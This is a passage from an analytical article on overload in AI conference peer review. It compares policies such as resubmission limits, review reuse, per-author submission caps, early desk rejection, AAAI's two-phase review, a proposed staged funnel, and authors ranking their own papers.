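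Bergstrom and Gross add resubmission to their model by dividing the elite journal into several equal ones with the same total space and letting authors try each once. In the example they calculate, fewer authors find it worthwhile to submit at all, but those who do may submit several times, so total submissions rise. The published papers are better, but authors and reviewers are worse off. Noisy reviews add to the problem because authors then learn little about their paper from a rejection and so have less reason to stop. If authors know their papers' quality exactly and can try unlimited journals, every submitted paper eventually gets in, as in the model by Zhang and colleagues.

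The feedback depends on more submissions making reviews less accurate, which Bergstrom and Gross assume rather than estimate from data. At ICLR, first-round review noise rose along with submissions from 2023 to 2025, but reviewers of the same paper did not disagree more, which they should have done if overload had made them careless. The noise may have risen because more authors submitted middling papers in the hope of acceptance, as the model predicts. Arbuzov and colleagues believe that such a loop may exist, but acknowledge that it cannot be tested with public ratings.

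The model may also understate the problem at conferences. When space is fixed, every additional submission lowers everyone's chances of acceptance, which discourages some authors from submitting. A conference that accepts a roughly constant share of submissions adds places as papers arrive, so this deterrent is weaker.

### Limiting attempts and reusing reviews

Conferences could act on the loop directly by limiting how often authors may submit the same paper, or by reusing its earlier reviews. With a limit of T attempts, the expected number of rounds is

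(1 − xᵀ) ÷ (1 − x), where x = r(1 − a)

The table uses the earlier values of 0.25 for a and 0.8 for r, with three reviews for each new paper.

| Rule | Rounds per paper | Reviews per paper | Papers eventually accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, three new reviews each time | 2.5 | 7.5 | 62.5% |
| At most three attempts | 1.96 | 5.9 | 49% |
| At most two attempts | 1.6 | 4.8 | 40% |
| No limit, one new review for each resubmission | 2.5 | 4.5 | 62.5% |

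A limit on how many times a paper can be submitted reduces the number of reviews by excluding papers, including good ones that were rejected twice by bad luck. It may not deter authors from submitting weak papers. Zhang and colleagues show that authors who know their paper's quality use the same standard to decide whether to submit it for the first time, with or without a limit. Conferences would also have to share records and recognise resubmitted papers even after a change of title and much of the text.

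Reusing reviews saves more in this example without excluding anyone, provided that judging a paper on its old reviews and one new one leaves its chance of acceptance unchanged. Some venues already pass reviews on. According to Zhang and colleagues, the AI conference IJCAI required authors to include earlier reviews with a resubmission. Bergstrom and Gross mention that *PLOS Biology*, which published their article, lets reviews follow a rejected paper to other journals. ACL Rolling Review lets authors keep their reviews when they take a paper to a conference.

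Zhang and colleagues tested reusing reviews in a simulation where authors and reviewers each judged a paper correctly 75% of the time. A paper could be submitted up to five times and received three new reviews each time. Counting old and new reviews equally reduced the review burden and slightly improved the conference's quality, compared with judging each attempt separately by the same standard. The best policies were strict for the first two rounds and more lenient afterwards, because authors who persist after several rejections usually have good reason to believe in their paper. Zhang and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and think that reusing reviews is "unlikely to be a game changer".

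They also report general resistance to the idea, perhaps because authors fear that a mistaken review will count against a paper for a long time. Suppose a paper's first three reviews are one point too low on average, and the next three are exactly right. If the conference averages all six, the paper scores half a point too low, whereas a fresh start would remove the error. Rejected papers are more likely than others to have had unlucky reviews. Six reviews are still more accurate than three on average, so the policy can improve the program as a whole while treating some papers unfairly.

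Another danger is that reviewers who see an old rejection may be swayed by it, just as reviewers at ACL 2018 moved towards one another's scores. The simulation leaves this out because its new reviewers judge independently. A conference could hide the old reviews until the new reviewers had submitted their own, but they would then have to read the paper without help from the earlier reports. Old reviews may also describe faults that the authors have since fixed. Showing reviewers the old reviews with a list of changes would let them check the fixes, a benefit that Zhang and colleagues do not model.

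A cooling-off period would make authors wait before resubmitting a rejected paper. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, doubling the wait between rounds lowers η from 0.7 to 0.49. The lowest chance of acceptance that makes submitting worthwhile then rises from 7% to 11%, which would deter some weak submissions. The rule would need the support of rival conferences, since authors could otherwise send the paper to one of them immediately.

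Zhang and colleagues warn against treating such results as recommendations, because their measures leave out the harm that delays do to authors. The ICLR chairs accept a similar harm in their 2027 limits on submissions, which may hold back junior researchers whose good papers received poor reviews elsewhere. A cooling-off period would add to that harm, since a tenured professor can wait a year for a second opinion more easily than a student about to look for a job.

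## Submission limits and early rejection

A cooling-off period would apply only to papers that another conference had rejected. Several conferences instead limit how many papers, new or old, one author may submit per round. Organisers can enforce this limit by counting how often each author's name appears, before anyone reads a paper.

### Caps and fees

*Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the submission caps at six large conferences up to 2025. Figures for later years come from the conferences' own instructions.

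| Conference | Year | Papers per author |
|---|---|---|
| IJCAI (AI) | 2018–2019 | 10 |
| IJCAI | 2020 | 6 |
| IJCAI | 2021–2025 | 8 |
| KDD (data mining) | 2024–2025 | 7 |
| The Web Conference | 2026 | 7 across all research tracks |
| WSDM (Web search and data mining) | 2021–2025 | 10 |
| AAAI | 2023–2025 | 10 |
| AAAI | 2027 | 10, not counting two special tracks |
| ICLR | 2027 | 20 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 2025 | 25 |
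| CVPR (computer vision) | 2025–2027 | 25 |

Caps on the number of papers per author have not stopped submissions from growing. IJCAI lowered its cap from ten papers to six for 2020 and still received 5,147 submissions, more than its reviewers could handle. AAAI introduced a cap of ten in 2023, and its submissions more than doubled between the 2025 and 2026 conferences. A cap affects only the most prolific authors, and ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of its 2026 authors had more than 20 papers. If growth comes mainly from additional authors, caps do little to slow it.

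ICLR's cap of 20 submissions per author is mainly meant to stop people from flooding the conference with low-quality papers. In 2026, no author had more than 20 papers accepted, and many who submitted more than 20 had acceptance rates well below average. The chairs do not consider 20 a reasonable number, because they find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to that many papers, and they write that they could have defended a much lower cap. They chose not to set one because junior researchers in large groups can't always control which papers the head of the group expects to co-author, and a low cap at short notice might have put those researchers at risk.

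A cap also gives authors a reason to divide their work into fewer papers. AAAI reinforces this with a rule that lets it reject papers for "thin slicing".

If an author exceeds the limit, the conference has to choose which papers to remove. The Web Conference keeps the first seven by submission number and desk rejects the rest. ICLR warns authors after they register their abstracts. If they are still over the limit at the paper deadline, it rejects papers at random until everyone complies.

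Both methods can hurt co-authors who did nothing wrong. Cao and colleagues give the example of a senior researcher who submits 11 papers under a cap of ten, one of which is a student's only submission. If the conference rejects that paper, the senior researcher still has ten and the student has none. Ideally, authors over the cap would lose only their excess papers, and nobody else would lose any. Cao and colleagues prove that this is always possible with two authors but can be impossible with three or more. Suppose the cap is one and three authors each write one paper with each of the others, so that every author is on two papers. Keeping one paper leaves one author with none, and keeping two puts somebody over the cap.

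Cao and colleagues propose software that chooses which papers to reject so that authors with few papers lose as little as possible. A senior author can also avoid the problem by dropping a paper before the deadline. But the research group then decides privately whose paper to drop, and a student may have little say.

IJCAI has also tried charging for submissions. Under IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), each submission to the 2026 conference cost $100, but was free if its authors appeared on no other submission. Someone who submitted two solo papers therefore paid $200. The money went towards rewarding reviewers. The organisers promised to assess the effects, but until they publish a comparison, nobody can say how many papers the fee deterred.

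The $100 fee is small compared with the reviewing work it is supposed to discourage. If a paper gets three reviews that take three hours each, the fee comes to about $11 per hour of reviewing. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, if an IJCAI paper were worth $10,000 to its authors, the fee would raise the minimum chance of acceptance at which submitting is worthwhile by one percentage point. It would deter only papers with almost no chance of acceptance, though there may be many of them.

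### ICLR's rule for new authors

ICLR's other limit for 2027 depends on authors' publication records. Each author may appear on at most one paper that has no author qualified to review for ICLR. CVPR adopted the same limit for 2027.

The chairs justify the rule with data from ICLR 2026, where about 20% of submissions had no author on the program committee. ICLR desk rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other submissions. About 15% of them had a single author, and about 40% had authors who had submitted more than one such paper. The chairs write that many of the papers in this group clearly contained low-quality or AI-generated content, but many others were excellent. Since ICLR accepted 27% of submissions overall, it would have accepted about 16% of the papers in this group that went to full review, compared with 31% of the others. About 460 of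 the 5,357 accepted papers would then have come from this group.

The 20% includes some papers that the 2027 rule would not restrict. The chairs compared author lists with the final program committee, but in 2026 ICLR had left some qualified authors off the committee because it did not need them. Papers by real newcomers may therefore have done worse than these figures suggest.

The same data give a rough estimate of how many submissions the rule can remove. If 40% of the group came from authors with several such papers, those papers made up 8% of all submissions. Each author could still have kept one paper, so the rule would have removed about 4% of all submissions if each had two, and at most 8% if they had many. The chairs expected the numbers to be much higher in 2027.

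They also acknowledge that some people are worse off. An established researcher from another field counts as new if none of their papers appeared at a venue on ICLR's list. The list leaves out The Web Conference and CHI, so someone who has published only at those two may submit just one paper to ICLR without a qualified co-author.

The chairs also concede that the rule could encourage gift authorship, in which someone is listed as an author of work they did not contribute to. Newcomers have a reason to seek a qualified co-author, who could ask for something in return. The chairs are watching for such arrangements, and the cap limits each person to 20 papers. But a researcher who lent their name to 20 papers would owe ICLR only six reviews, while those papers would need about 60.

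ICLR has not yet published the effects of the two limits. The number of rated papers still rose by 115% in 2027, though it might have risen more without the limits. By early November, ICLR had desk rejected 1,682 papers for all reasons, about 4% of the total, so the limits cannot have removed more than that after the paper deadline. They may have had more effect before the deadline, since some of the abstracts that never became papers probably belonged to authors whom ICLR had warned about exceeding a limit.

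Computational linguists have adopted a stricter policy. From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) limits the number of papers reviewed to what the available reviewers can handle. Authors must supply a qualified reviewer or chair for each paper, and papers without one enter a lottery for any remaining places. The organisers report that 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record, and that some submissions were spam.

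If ARR's 10,636 reviewers had done four reviews each in May, they could have given three reviews to about 14,200 papers, and ARR would have had to turn away about 2,900. The policy keeps the load manageable no matter how many papers arrive, which a cap on each author cannot do. But it is harder on newcomers, because ARR may reject a newcomer's only paper by lottery, while ICLR lets a new author submit one paper on the same terms as everyone else. ARR plans a mentoring system for people who aren't yet qualified to review.

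### Simulating the limits

In their proposal for redesigning peer review, Arbuzov and colleagues tested submission limits in a simulated conference whose reviews are as noisy as those at NeurIPS. The simulated authors differ in ability, which partly predicts the quality of their papers. The conference runs for three rounds so that some authors build up a record. Authors without a past acceptance count as new.

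The simulation leaves out the cap of 20 because it would affect few authors. Instead, Arbuzov and colleagues tried a self-limit under which each lead author submits only the two papers they think are best. They also tried a strict rule that admits a paper only if one of its authors has had a paper accepted before.

| Limit | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Blocked papers led by the newest authors | Papers in the top 3% by quality that are accepted |
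|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | n/a | 91% |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 3.6% | about 4% | 76% | 89% |
| Past acceptance required | 10% | 10% | 68% | 84% |
| Self-limit of two | 24% | 24% | 29% | 89% |

The last column counts all papers written, including those a limit kept out. The newest authors make up about 29% of the simulated authors, and both rules based on past acceptance affect them far more than others.

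In the simulation, the papers blocked by ICLR's rule are as good on average as the rest. Past acceptance is a weak sign of ability there because reviews are noisy, and authors with a past acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the others. ICLR's own data do not fit this result, since papers without a committee member succeeded about half as often as papers with one. Arbuzov and colleagues gave newcomers the same range of ability as everyone else, so they probably underestimate how weak the blocked papers would be.

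Arbuzov and colleagues object that the self-limit keeps about 6% of the top papers from being submitted. But the share of top papers accepted falls only from 91% to 89%, the same as under ICLR's rule, because the conference accepts as many papers as before and the remaining good ones have less competition. The self-limit also saves about six times as many hours as ICLR's rule. On these figures, a very low cap looks better than a rule based on past acceptances. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer would.

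Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation has no low-effort submissions, which are the ICLR chairs' main target, so it cannot show the benefit of removing them. If a new author uploads 30 papers written by AI, ICLR's rule removes 29 of them. The author could get around the rule by spreading the papers over several names, though OpenReview moderates new profiles without an institutional email address.

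Some submissions seem to fit this description. An editor of TMLR, which introduced yearly quotas for authors in June 2026, invited authors to discuss ten submissions headed for desk rejection. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. But a sample of ten papers already facing rejection cannot show how common the problem is. ICLR could help by publishing how many papers each new author submitted and how those papers fared.

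Even if a submission limit removed all the low-effort papers, choosing among the rest would still be difficult. In their study of ICLR ratings, Arbuzov and colleagues point out that decisions near the cutoff were already poor in 2023, when fewer than 5,000 papers received ratings.

### Rejecting weak papers early

Per-author submission limits apply regardless of a paper's quality. Some conferences therefore have experienced committee members skim every paper and reject those with little chance of acceptance, in addition to ordinary desk rejections.

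| Conference | Submissions | Early rejections on likely merit |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | about 11% |
| IJCAI 2020 | 4,734 | 2,268 (48%) |
| CHI 2026 | 6,730 | 492 (7%) |
| CSCW 2026 | 637 | 270 (42%) |

The IJCAI figure leaves out papers that broke the rules or that authors withdrew.

At NeurIPS 2020, area chairs skimmed the papers to choose which to reject without full review, and senior area chairs checked their choices. Synced's *Poorly-Explained NeurIPS 2020 Desk-Rejects Peeve ML Researchers* (2020) describes complaints that the process was noisy and unhelpful. Area chairs could reject a paper by ticking a box next to a one-sentence reason, so some authors learned almost nothing about what was wrong. Aurelien Lucchi, an area chair, proposed requiring a written explanation.

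CHI's newer version requires more people to agree. According to CHI (2025), the chairs of each subcommittee flag doubtful papers, and an associate chair, whose role resembles an area chair's, reads each one more closely. A second associate chair must agree before the subcommittee chairs and then the papers chairs consider the rejection. The first associate chair also writes a report for the authors. The four grounds for this "assisted desk rejection" are a grossly inadequate literature review, too little detail about the methods, too little data to support the claims, and a contribution much too small for the paper's length.

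In *Insights Into the Papers Track (Assisted) Desk Rejections*, Mayer, Freeman and Zaga give figures for each subcommittee that add up to 492 such rejections in 2026. About 48% were for problems with the literature review and 36% for too small a contribution. The rate ranged from 1% of submissions in visualization to 17% in health. The reasons also varied. The subcommittee for qualitative studies of people cited a small contribution in 86% of its rejections, while the one for quantitative studies cited the literature review in 81%. The papers may have had different faults, but the chairs may also have applied the criteria differently.

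These rejections saved CHI a modest amount of work, since they made up only about 12% of the 4,122 first-round rejections that Mayer and colleagues report.

CSCW, a conference on how groups use computers to work together, used the procedure much more heavily. After 41 ordinary and 270 assisted desk rejections, it sent 325 of its 637 submissions to the first round of review. It reviewed 314 of these after withdrawals and accepted 194 (62% of those reviewed). Reviewers therefore spent most of their time on papers that were accepted. But the organisers added a committee meeting for the early decisions, and they acknowledge that the whole new process took a lot of time and effort. A high acceptance rate after screening also can't show how many good papers the screening removed.

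In 2020, IJCAI assigned each paper to seven or ten senior committee members, who spent five to ten minutes on it and voted on whether it deserved full review (Bessiere, 2021, *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase*). An area chair then decided. To check these rejections, Bessiere, who ran the process, sent 100 randomly chosen rejected papers to full review under different senior committee members and area chairs.

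IJCAI accepted eight of the 100 papers after full review, compared with 23.8% of papers that both the voters and the area chair had supported. If the same 8% applies to the other 2,168 early rejections, IJCAI would have accepted about 170 of them after full review, compared with the 591 papers it did accept. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 90 to 325.

After reading the reviews of the eight papers, Bessiere thought the early stage had clearly been wrong to reject two. Four were borderline or disputed, and full review had perhaps been wrong to accept the other two. Bessiere was not a neutral judge, having designed the procedure, but full review makes similar mistakes. At NeurIPS 2021, each committee accepted about 15% of the papers that the other had rejected. NeurIPS accepted a larger share of papers overall, which raises that figure, but IJCAI's early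 rejections do not look much less reliable than rejections after full review.

The early stage also saved far more time than it used. Seven to ten votes at five to ten minutes each take 35 to 100 minutes per paper, or 2,800 to 8,000 hours for the 4,804 papers that entered this stage. Four reviews at three hours each for the 2,168 papers would have taken about 26,000 hours. The estimate excludes the area chairs' time.

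Some of that time may have been unnecessary. Both clear mistakes were papers that most voters had supported but an area chair had rejected. Bessiere calculates that IJCAI could have relied on the votes alone, sending a paper to full review if about two-thirds of voters supported it. That would have added 126 full reviews and saved both papers. The evidence is thin because it rests on so few papers, but votes from several people are also less vulnerable to one person's taste.

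Early readers gave "lack of novelty" or "too incremental" as reasons much more often than full reviewers did, and mentioned technical flaws less often. A reader can notice in ten minutes that a method looks familiar, but can seldom check a proof in that time. Early rejection may therefore be especially risky for replications and other careful work that does not look new.

IJCAI rejected 49% of papers in the fastest-growing areas (machine learning, vision and language processing) before full review, compared with 28% in most other areas. Among papers that reached full review, 21% of those in the fastest-growing areas got in, compared with 28% elsewhere, which suggests that the early readers had not been too strict with them. Bessiere raised the possibility of screening only the overloaded areas, which would spare the others the extra work but make a paper's treatment depend on its subject.

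## Staged review, rolling review and other redesigns

IJCAI's early readers had at most ten minutes for each paper. For its 2021 conference, AAAI tried a more careful filter, giving every paper two full reviews and using them to decide which papers should get more reviews.

### Two-phase review at AAAI

In *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) describe the two-phase review process they ran for AAAI. In the first phase, 7,133 full papers each got two reviewers. If both recommended rejection with enough confidence, AAAI rejected the paper at once and sent the authors both reviews, but gave them no chance to reply. Every other paper got at least two more reviewers in the second phase, then went through the usual rebuttal, discussion and decision.

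AAAI rejected 2,615 papers (37%) in the first phase. Two reviews for every paper and two more for each of the remaining 4,518 come to about 23,300 reviews. That is 18% fewer than if every paper had received four, but about 1,900 more than under AAAI's earlier practice of three reviews per paper. The reviews saved by rejecting papers early went toward a fourth review for those that remained. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that the fourth review mattered near the cutoff, where a paper's average score could move by up to two points on a ten-point scale depending on which three of its reviews they counted.

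Two harsh reviewers could eliminate a paper in the first phase that others would have accepted. AAAI did not measure this risk by sending a random sample of rejected papers to the second phase, but it had similar data from 231 papers. It had promoted these regardless of their scores because a reviewer had failed to deliver a review or had reported low confidence. Each paper ended up with at least four confident reviews, so Leyton-Brown and colleagues could draw two of those reviews at random and check whether they alone would have led to rejection. They estimated that a paper rejected in the first phase would have had a 2.9% chance of acceptance had it advanced, which implies that AAAI rejected about 76 papers it would otherwise have accepted.

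The 2.9% estimate depends on only 16 papers, those that AAAI accepted out of the 231 promoted. AAAI accepted 7% of the promoted papers and 21% of all submissions, so the promoted papers may have been unusually weak, in which case the estimate is too low. But even doubled, it would be below the 8% that Bessiere found among IJCAI's early rejections.

First-phase reviewers took part in the discussion as often as second-phase reviewers did, at 55%. Critics had also worried that they would lose interest, because the discussion began almost a month after they had finished reviewing. Area chairs recommended accepting 37.6% of second-phase papers, or about 22% of all submissions, which was close to AAAI's average for the previous five years. Critics had feared that area chairs would accept the usual fraction of second-phase papers and forget how many AAAI had already rejected.

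Second-phase reviewers gave lower scores, by 0.29 points on average. Part of the gap is a statistical effect, because some papers pass the first phase after being assigned generous reviewers, and new reviewers are likely to be less generous. When Leyton-Brown and colleagues simulated reviewers who behaved identically in both phases, second-phase scores were still 0.18 points lower.

Papers that NeurIPS or EMNLP, a language-processing conference, had just rejected could also enter AAAI's second phase directly if they had scored roughly in the top half at those conferences. Their old reviews replaced the first phase, a rare case of rival conferences sharing reviews. AAAI received 688 such papers and accepted 268, or 39%.

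The most serious complaint about two-phase review is that a mistaken review can get a paper rejected before its authors can respond. PLDI, a programming languages conference, avoids this by collecting at least three reviews and letting authors respond before an early rejection, but that takes more time and more reviews. With two phases, organisers also have to chase late reviewers twice. ICML gave up an earlier, largely manual version in 2011 because it had become too slow and unwieldy, then adopted AAAI's design in 2022. AAAI still reviewed papers in two phases in 2026.

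### Sorting summaries before reading papers

AAAI's first phase still requires two full reviews per paper. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a redesign of peer review that replaces this phase with a "staged funnel", which would take much less work. An AI system first reads each paper and turns back those that are badly written or contain basic errors. It also drafts a short four-part summary of the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence, which the paper's authors correct and approve.

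One author of each submission serves as a reader and needs no publication record. Readers rank the summaries in random sets of ten from best to worst, without writing anything. Twenty readers rank each paper's summary, and the conference averages those ranks. The top 30% of submissions become finalists and each get three full reviews, which check whether the paper does what its summary says it does. The final ranking combines the summary ranks with the full reviews.

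| Stage, for 1,000 submissions | Papers in | Papers out | Human work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI check | 1,000 | 800 | None | 0 |
| Sorting summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 sets of ten, one hour each | 1,600 |
| Full review | 300 | 245 | 900 reviews, two hours each | 1,800 |
| Total | | | | 3,400 |

Three full reviews for each of the 1,000 papers would take 6,000 hours, so the funnel saves 43%. The saving depends on how long the tasks take. At three hours per review, the average that ISMIR's reviewers reported, the funnel would take 4,300 hours instead of 9,000, a saving of 52%. At two hours per review, if readers needed twelve minutes for each summary instead of six, the funnel would take 5,000 hours and save only 17%. The funnel totals exclude the half hour that Arbuzov and colleagues expect authors to spend on each summary, which adds 500 hours per 1,000 papers.

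They tested the design in the same simulated conference they used for submission limits, with review noise based on the 2014 NeurIPS experiment. The table includes two less favourable versions of the funnel. In one, readers judge summaries with three times as much noise as in a full review. In the other, a paper's readers share part of their error in judging it.

| Simulated conference | Papers between the top 3% and top 10% that are accepted | Rerun overlap |
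|---|---|---|
| Three full reviews for every paper | 74% | 51% |
| Staged funnel | 95.5% | 73% |
| Funnel, summaries three times as noisy | 86% | 60% |
| Funnel, some error common to all readers | 81.5% | 57% |

In the main version, the share of bottom-half papers that are accepted falls from 5% to 0.3%. Ordinary review would need about 15 full reviews per paper to do as well near the cutoff.

The improvement comes from averaging. Arbuzov and colleagues put the noise of one full review at 2.45 times the variance in quality between papers. Averaging three reviews reduces it to 0.82 times, and averaging twenty independent judgements reduces it to 0.12. Their main version assumes that each placing of a summary is only as noisy as a full review, which means that someone who spends six minutes on a summary judges the paper as well as a reviewer who spends two hours on the whole text.

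More noise from each reader would do limited damage, since averaging removes most of it. It would be more serious if a summary misled all twenty readers in the same way, because averaging would not correct a shared mistake. This could happen if the paper's main strength was a careful proof that four short paragraphs cannot convey. If such distortions had a variance of about 0.7 on the same scale, the error variance for twenty placings would rise from 0.12 to 0.82, making them no more accurate than three full reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues tested errors that affect summaries and full papers alike, but not errors that come from the summary itself.

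### Evidence from a telescope and a systems conference

ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, already has applicants judge one another. Each team that wants telescope time names a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals. If the reviewer does not finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026), which Arbuzov and colleagues cite as support, compares this system with the expert panels ALMA used before. It covers 8,086 proposals and 80,814 reviews under the new system. The ranks that reviewers gave the same proposal had a typical spread of 2.63, nearly the same as the 2.59 that Carpenter and Corvillón calculated for panel members scoring independently. Discussion reduced the panels' spread to 2.40.

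Applicants therefore agreed with one another about as well as the experts had before they talked. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names when it made the switch, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated in its data. Agreement was low in both systems, since places assigned at random would have a spread of about 2.9. By a rough calculation, this level of agreement implies about twice as much noise per reader as Arbuzov and colleagues assume. In their simulation, the funnel still accepts about 90% of papers between the top 3% and the top 10% when every human judgement is that noisy.

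ALMA's experience supports using applicants as reviewers, but they read the full proposals, so it doesn't test the main assumption about summaries. The closest evidence on summaries comes from ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture, programming languages and operating systems. According to SIGOPS's *A New ASPLOS Conference Submission Process*, submissions to the conference grew from 232 in 2016 to 398 in 2021. For the 2021 conference, authors wrote a two-page abstract to go with the full paper. At least five committee members and one outside reviewer judged each abstract, and the chairs sent 55% of submissions to full review.

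The chairs, Christos Kozyrakis and Emery Berger, reported the results on the blog Computer Architecture Today. They compared 1,083 pairs of scores in which the same reviewer had judged both the abstract and the paper on a four-level scale. The two scores matched in 45.5% of cases and differed by one level in 37.7%. In only 1.5% of cases were the scores at opposite ends of the scale. If the scores had been unrelated and spread evenly over the four levels, 25% would have matched.

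This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well abstracts work for screening. Reviewers may have stuck to their earlier opinion when they read the full paper. The comparison also leaves out the 45% of submissions that the chairs rejected on their abstracts, which would include any good papers rejected by mistake. On the other hand, reviewers applied a stricter standard to the full papers, which would have reduced agreement. ASPLOS could have settled this by sending a random sample of the rejected submissions to full review, as IJCAI did with its early rejections.

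Short proposals do not always save much work either. In 2012, two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation began asking for four-page preliminary proposals and turned away about three-quarters of them. Arbuzov and colleagues cite figures showing that reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but also by 24% in the comparison programs.

At ASPLOS, an abstract went forward if a single committee member strongly supported it, and that member was in effect volunteering to review the paper. The funnel has no such safeguard. It averages twenty readers' placings, so a paper that three readers love and seventeen dislike will fail. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their process may favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute. Their model cannot test this, because it contains no papers that divide opinion. Readers could also rank rivals'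 papers low to help their own. The conference could prevent this by having them judge only papers outside their own competing group.

Saving these hours would leave authors with less feedback. Of every 1,000 papers, 700 would get no written human review. Of those, 200 would get only a report from the AI check, and 500 would get that report and their average rank among ten papers. Birman and Schneider proposed something similar in 2009 to discourage half-finished submissions. But students without experienced colleagues would lose advice that is hard to get elsewhere.

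### Authors ranking their own papers

Authors know things about their work that no reviewer can learn in two hours, but they have every reason to exaggerate. The statistician Weijie Su proposed a way around this in 2021, called the Isotonic Mechanism. An author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst before the reviews arrive. The conference then changes the review scores as little as possible to make them fit that order:

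minimise (y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)²

Here y is a paper's average review score and r is its adjusted score. No paper may have a higher r than one the author ranked above it. Suppose an author's four papers have average review scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third above the second. The mechanism gives each of those two papers the average of their two scores, so the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

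Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proved that under certain conditions authors do best by ranking their own papers honestly. The adjustment never changes the total of an author's scores and can only make them more equal. A false ranking will usually conflict with more of the reviews and so cause more averaging. An author who prefers one very high score and one low score to two middling ones therefore has a reason to be honest.

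The proof assumes that authors know the true order of their papers, and that reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper. It also assumes that an author's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each paper, and that each additional point on a paper's score is worth at least as much as the one before. This last condition fits an author hoping for a best-paper award. Asking authors for actual scores would not work, because they would report high scores.

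Most authors want as many acceptances as possible, which violates the last condition. Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023), in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*, describe how such authors can benefit from a false ranking. Suppose a conference accepts papers with at least 6 points, and an author has one outstanding paper that scores 9 and two borderline ones that score 5.5. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, and the conference accepts one paper. If the author ranks the outstanding paper last, the mechanism has to average the three scores, so each paper gets 6.67 and the conference accepts all three.

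Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su propose using an author's ranking of their own papers to decide which ones to review. In the simplest version, the conference reviews the top-ranked paper first and reviews the next only if it accepts the first. An author who puts a weak paper at the top risks having the rest go unreviewed, so even authors who care only about the number of acceptances have a reason to rank honestly. In a simulation based on ICLR scores from 2021 to 2023, a more lenient version reduced the number of reviews by about 20% without lowering the quality of the accepted papers.

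A conference cannot review one author's ten papers in sequence within three months, and reviewing them all at once and then ignoring some of the reviews saves no work. A student's only paper could also go unread if a senior co-author ranked it below a paper that failed.

In 2023, ICML tested authors' rankings of their own submissions without using them in decisions. Su, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions (*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, 2024). The papers that authors ranked highest had an average review score of 4.80 before the rebuttal, and those they ranked lowest averaged 4.50. In 42% of cases, an author's lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as their highest-ranked one.

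To measure accuracy, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the authors' rankings, and compared the result with the average score from the paper's other reviews. *Rejoinder* (2026), their later reply to critics, reports that the adjustment reduced the average squared error from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two submissions, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each. Authors' rankings can therefore help predict other reviewers' scores, which are not the same as a paper's merit.

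Over the next 16 months, the papers that authors had ranked highest received on average twice as many citations as those they had ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' top choices. Some of those 17 would be expected by chance, since an author with two papers has to rank one of them first, and authors may also have done more to publicise their favourites.

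ICML began using the rankings in 2026, but only to find papers whose reviews might need another look. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, explain the steps:

1. Authors with several submissions may rank them right after the paper deadline. Nobody has to.
2. ICML adjusts the scores separately for each author who supplies a ranking, and averages the results for papers with several such authors.
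3. It sorts papers into a few groups according to how far the adjusted score is from the original one.
4. Area chairs see a paper's group, but not whether its authors thought the score too high or too low. They can bring in another reviewer or reread the reviews.

Hiding the direction of the disagreement makes it harder to profit from a false ranking but does not remove the temptation. The author in the example could still get extra attention for two borderline papers by ranking the outstanding one last, though that paper would attract attention too. ICML chose simple averaging across co-authors because it reduced errors most in the pilot studies, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that it does not generally guarantee honesty. Guo, Su and colleagues (2023) obtained such a guarantee in *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* by dividing papers into blocks with the same set of authors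 and ranking within each block, although smaller blocks contain less information.

Only 59% of authors in the 2023 survey said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions, so the survey's results may not hold when the rankings count. The method also helps prolific authors most. About 24% of ICML 2023 authors had more than one submission, though 77% of papers had at least one such author. ICML ran a randomised experiment on the rankings in 2026 to measure these effects, and the results are due later that year.

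### Rolling and journal-style review

Rolling review keeps full reviews but changes when they happen. At ARR, an author who misses a deadline waits two months for the next one instead of a year. Once the reviews are finished, authors can take them to one of the conferences that use the service.

VLDB, the database conference, has moved closer to a journal. It publishes its research papers in the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment*, which accepts submissions every month, and authors present accepted work at the next conference. TMLR is a journal with no conference of its own. At both, reviewers can ask for a revision and then judge the revised paper, so a paper with a fixable fault does not have to be resubmitted elsewhere to new reviewers.

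None of these redesigns increases the number of reviews a community can write in a year, but reusing reviews can reduce the number it needs. In the earlier example, asking for one new review instead of three at each resubmission cut the work by 40%. ARR's submissions more than doubled in a year, which is enough to cancel a saving of that size. ARR had also been sharing reviews for years, so it had no such saving left to make. This is why ARR is overloaded even though it was designed to relieve overload, and TMLR had to introduce author quotas in the same year.

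Rolling review lets authors resubmit a good paper sooner after an unlucky rejection, but shorter waits can also add to the reviewing load. In the resubmission model by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, halving the wait between rounds lowers the minimum chance of acceptance that makes submitting worthwhile from 7% to about 4%, so authors keep submitting weaker papers.

### What the conferences are for

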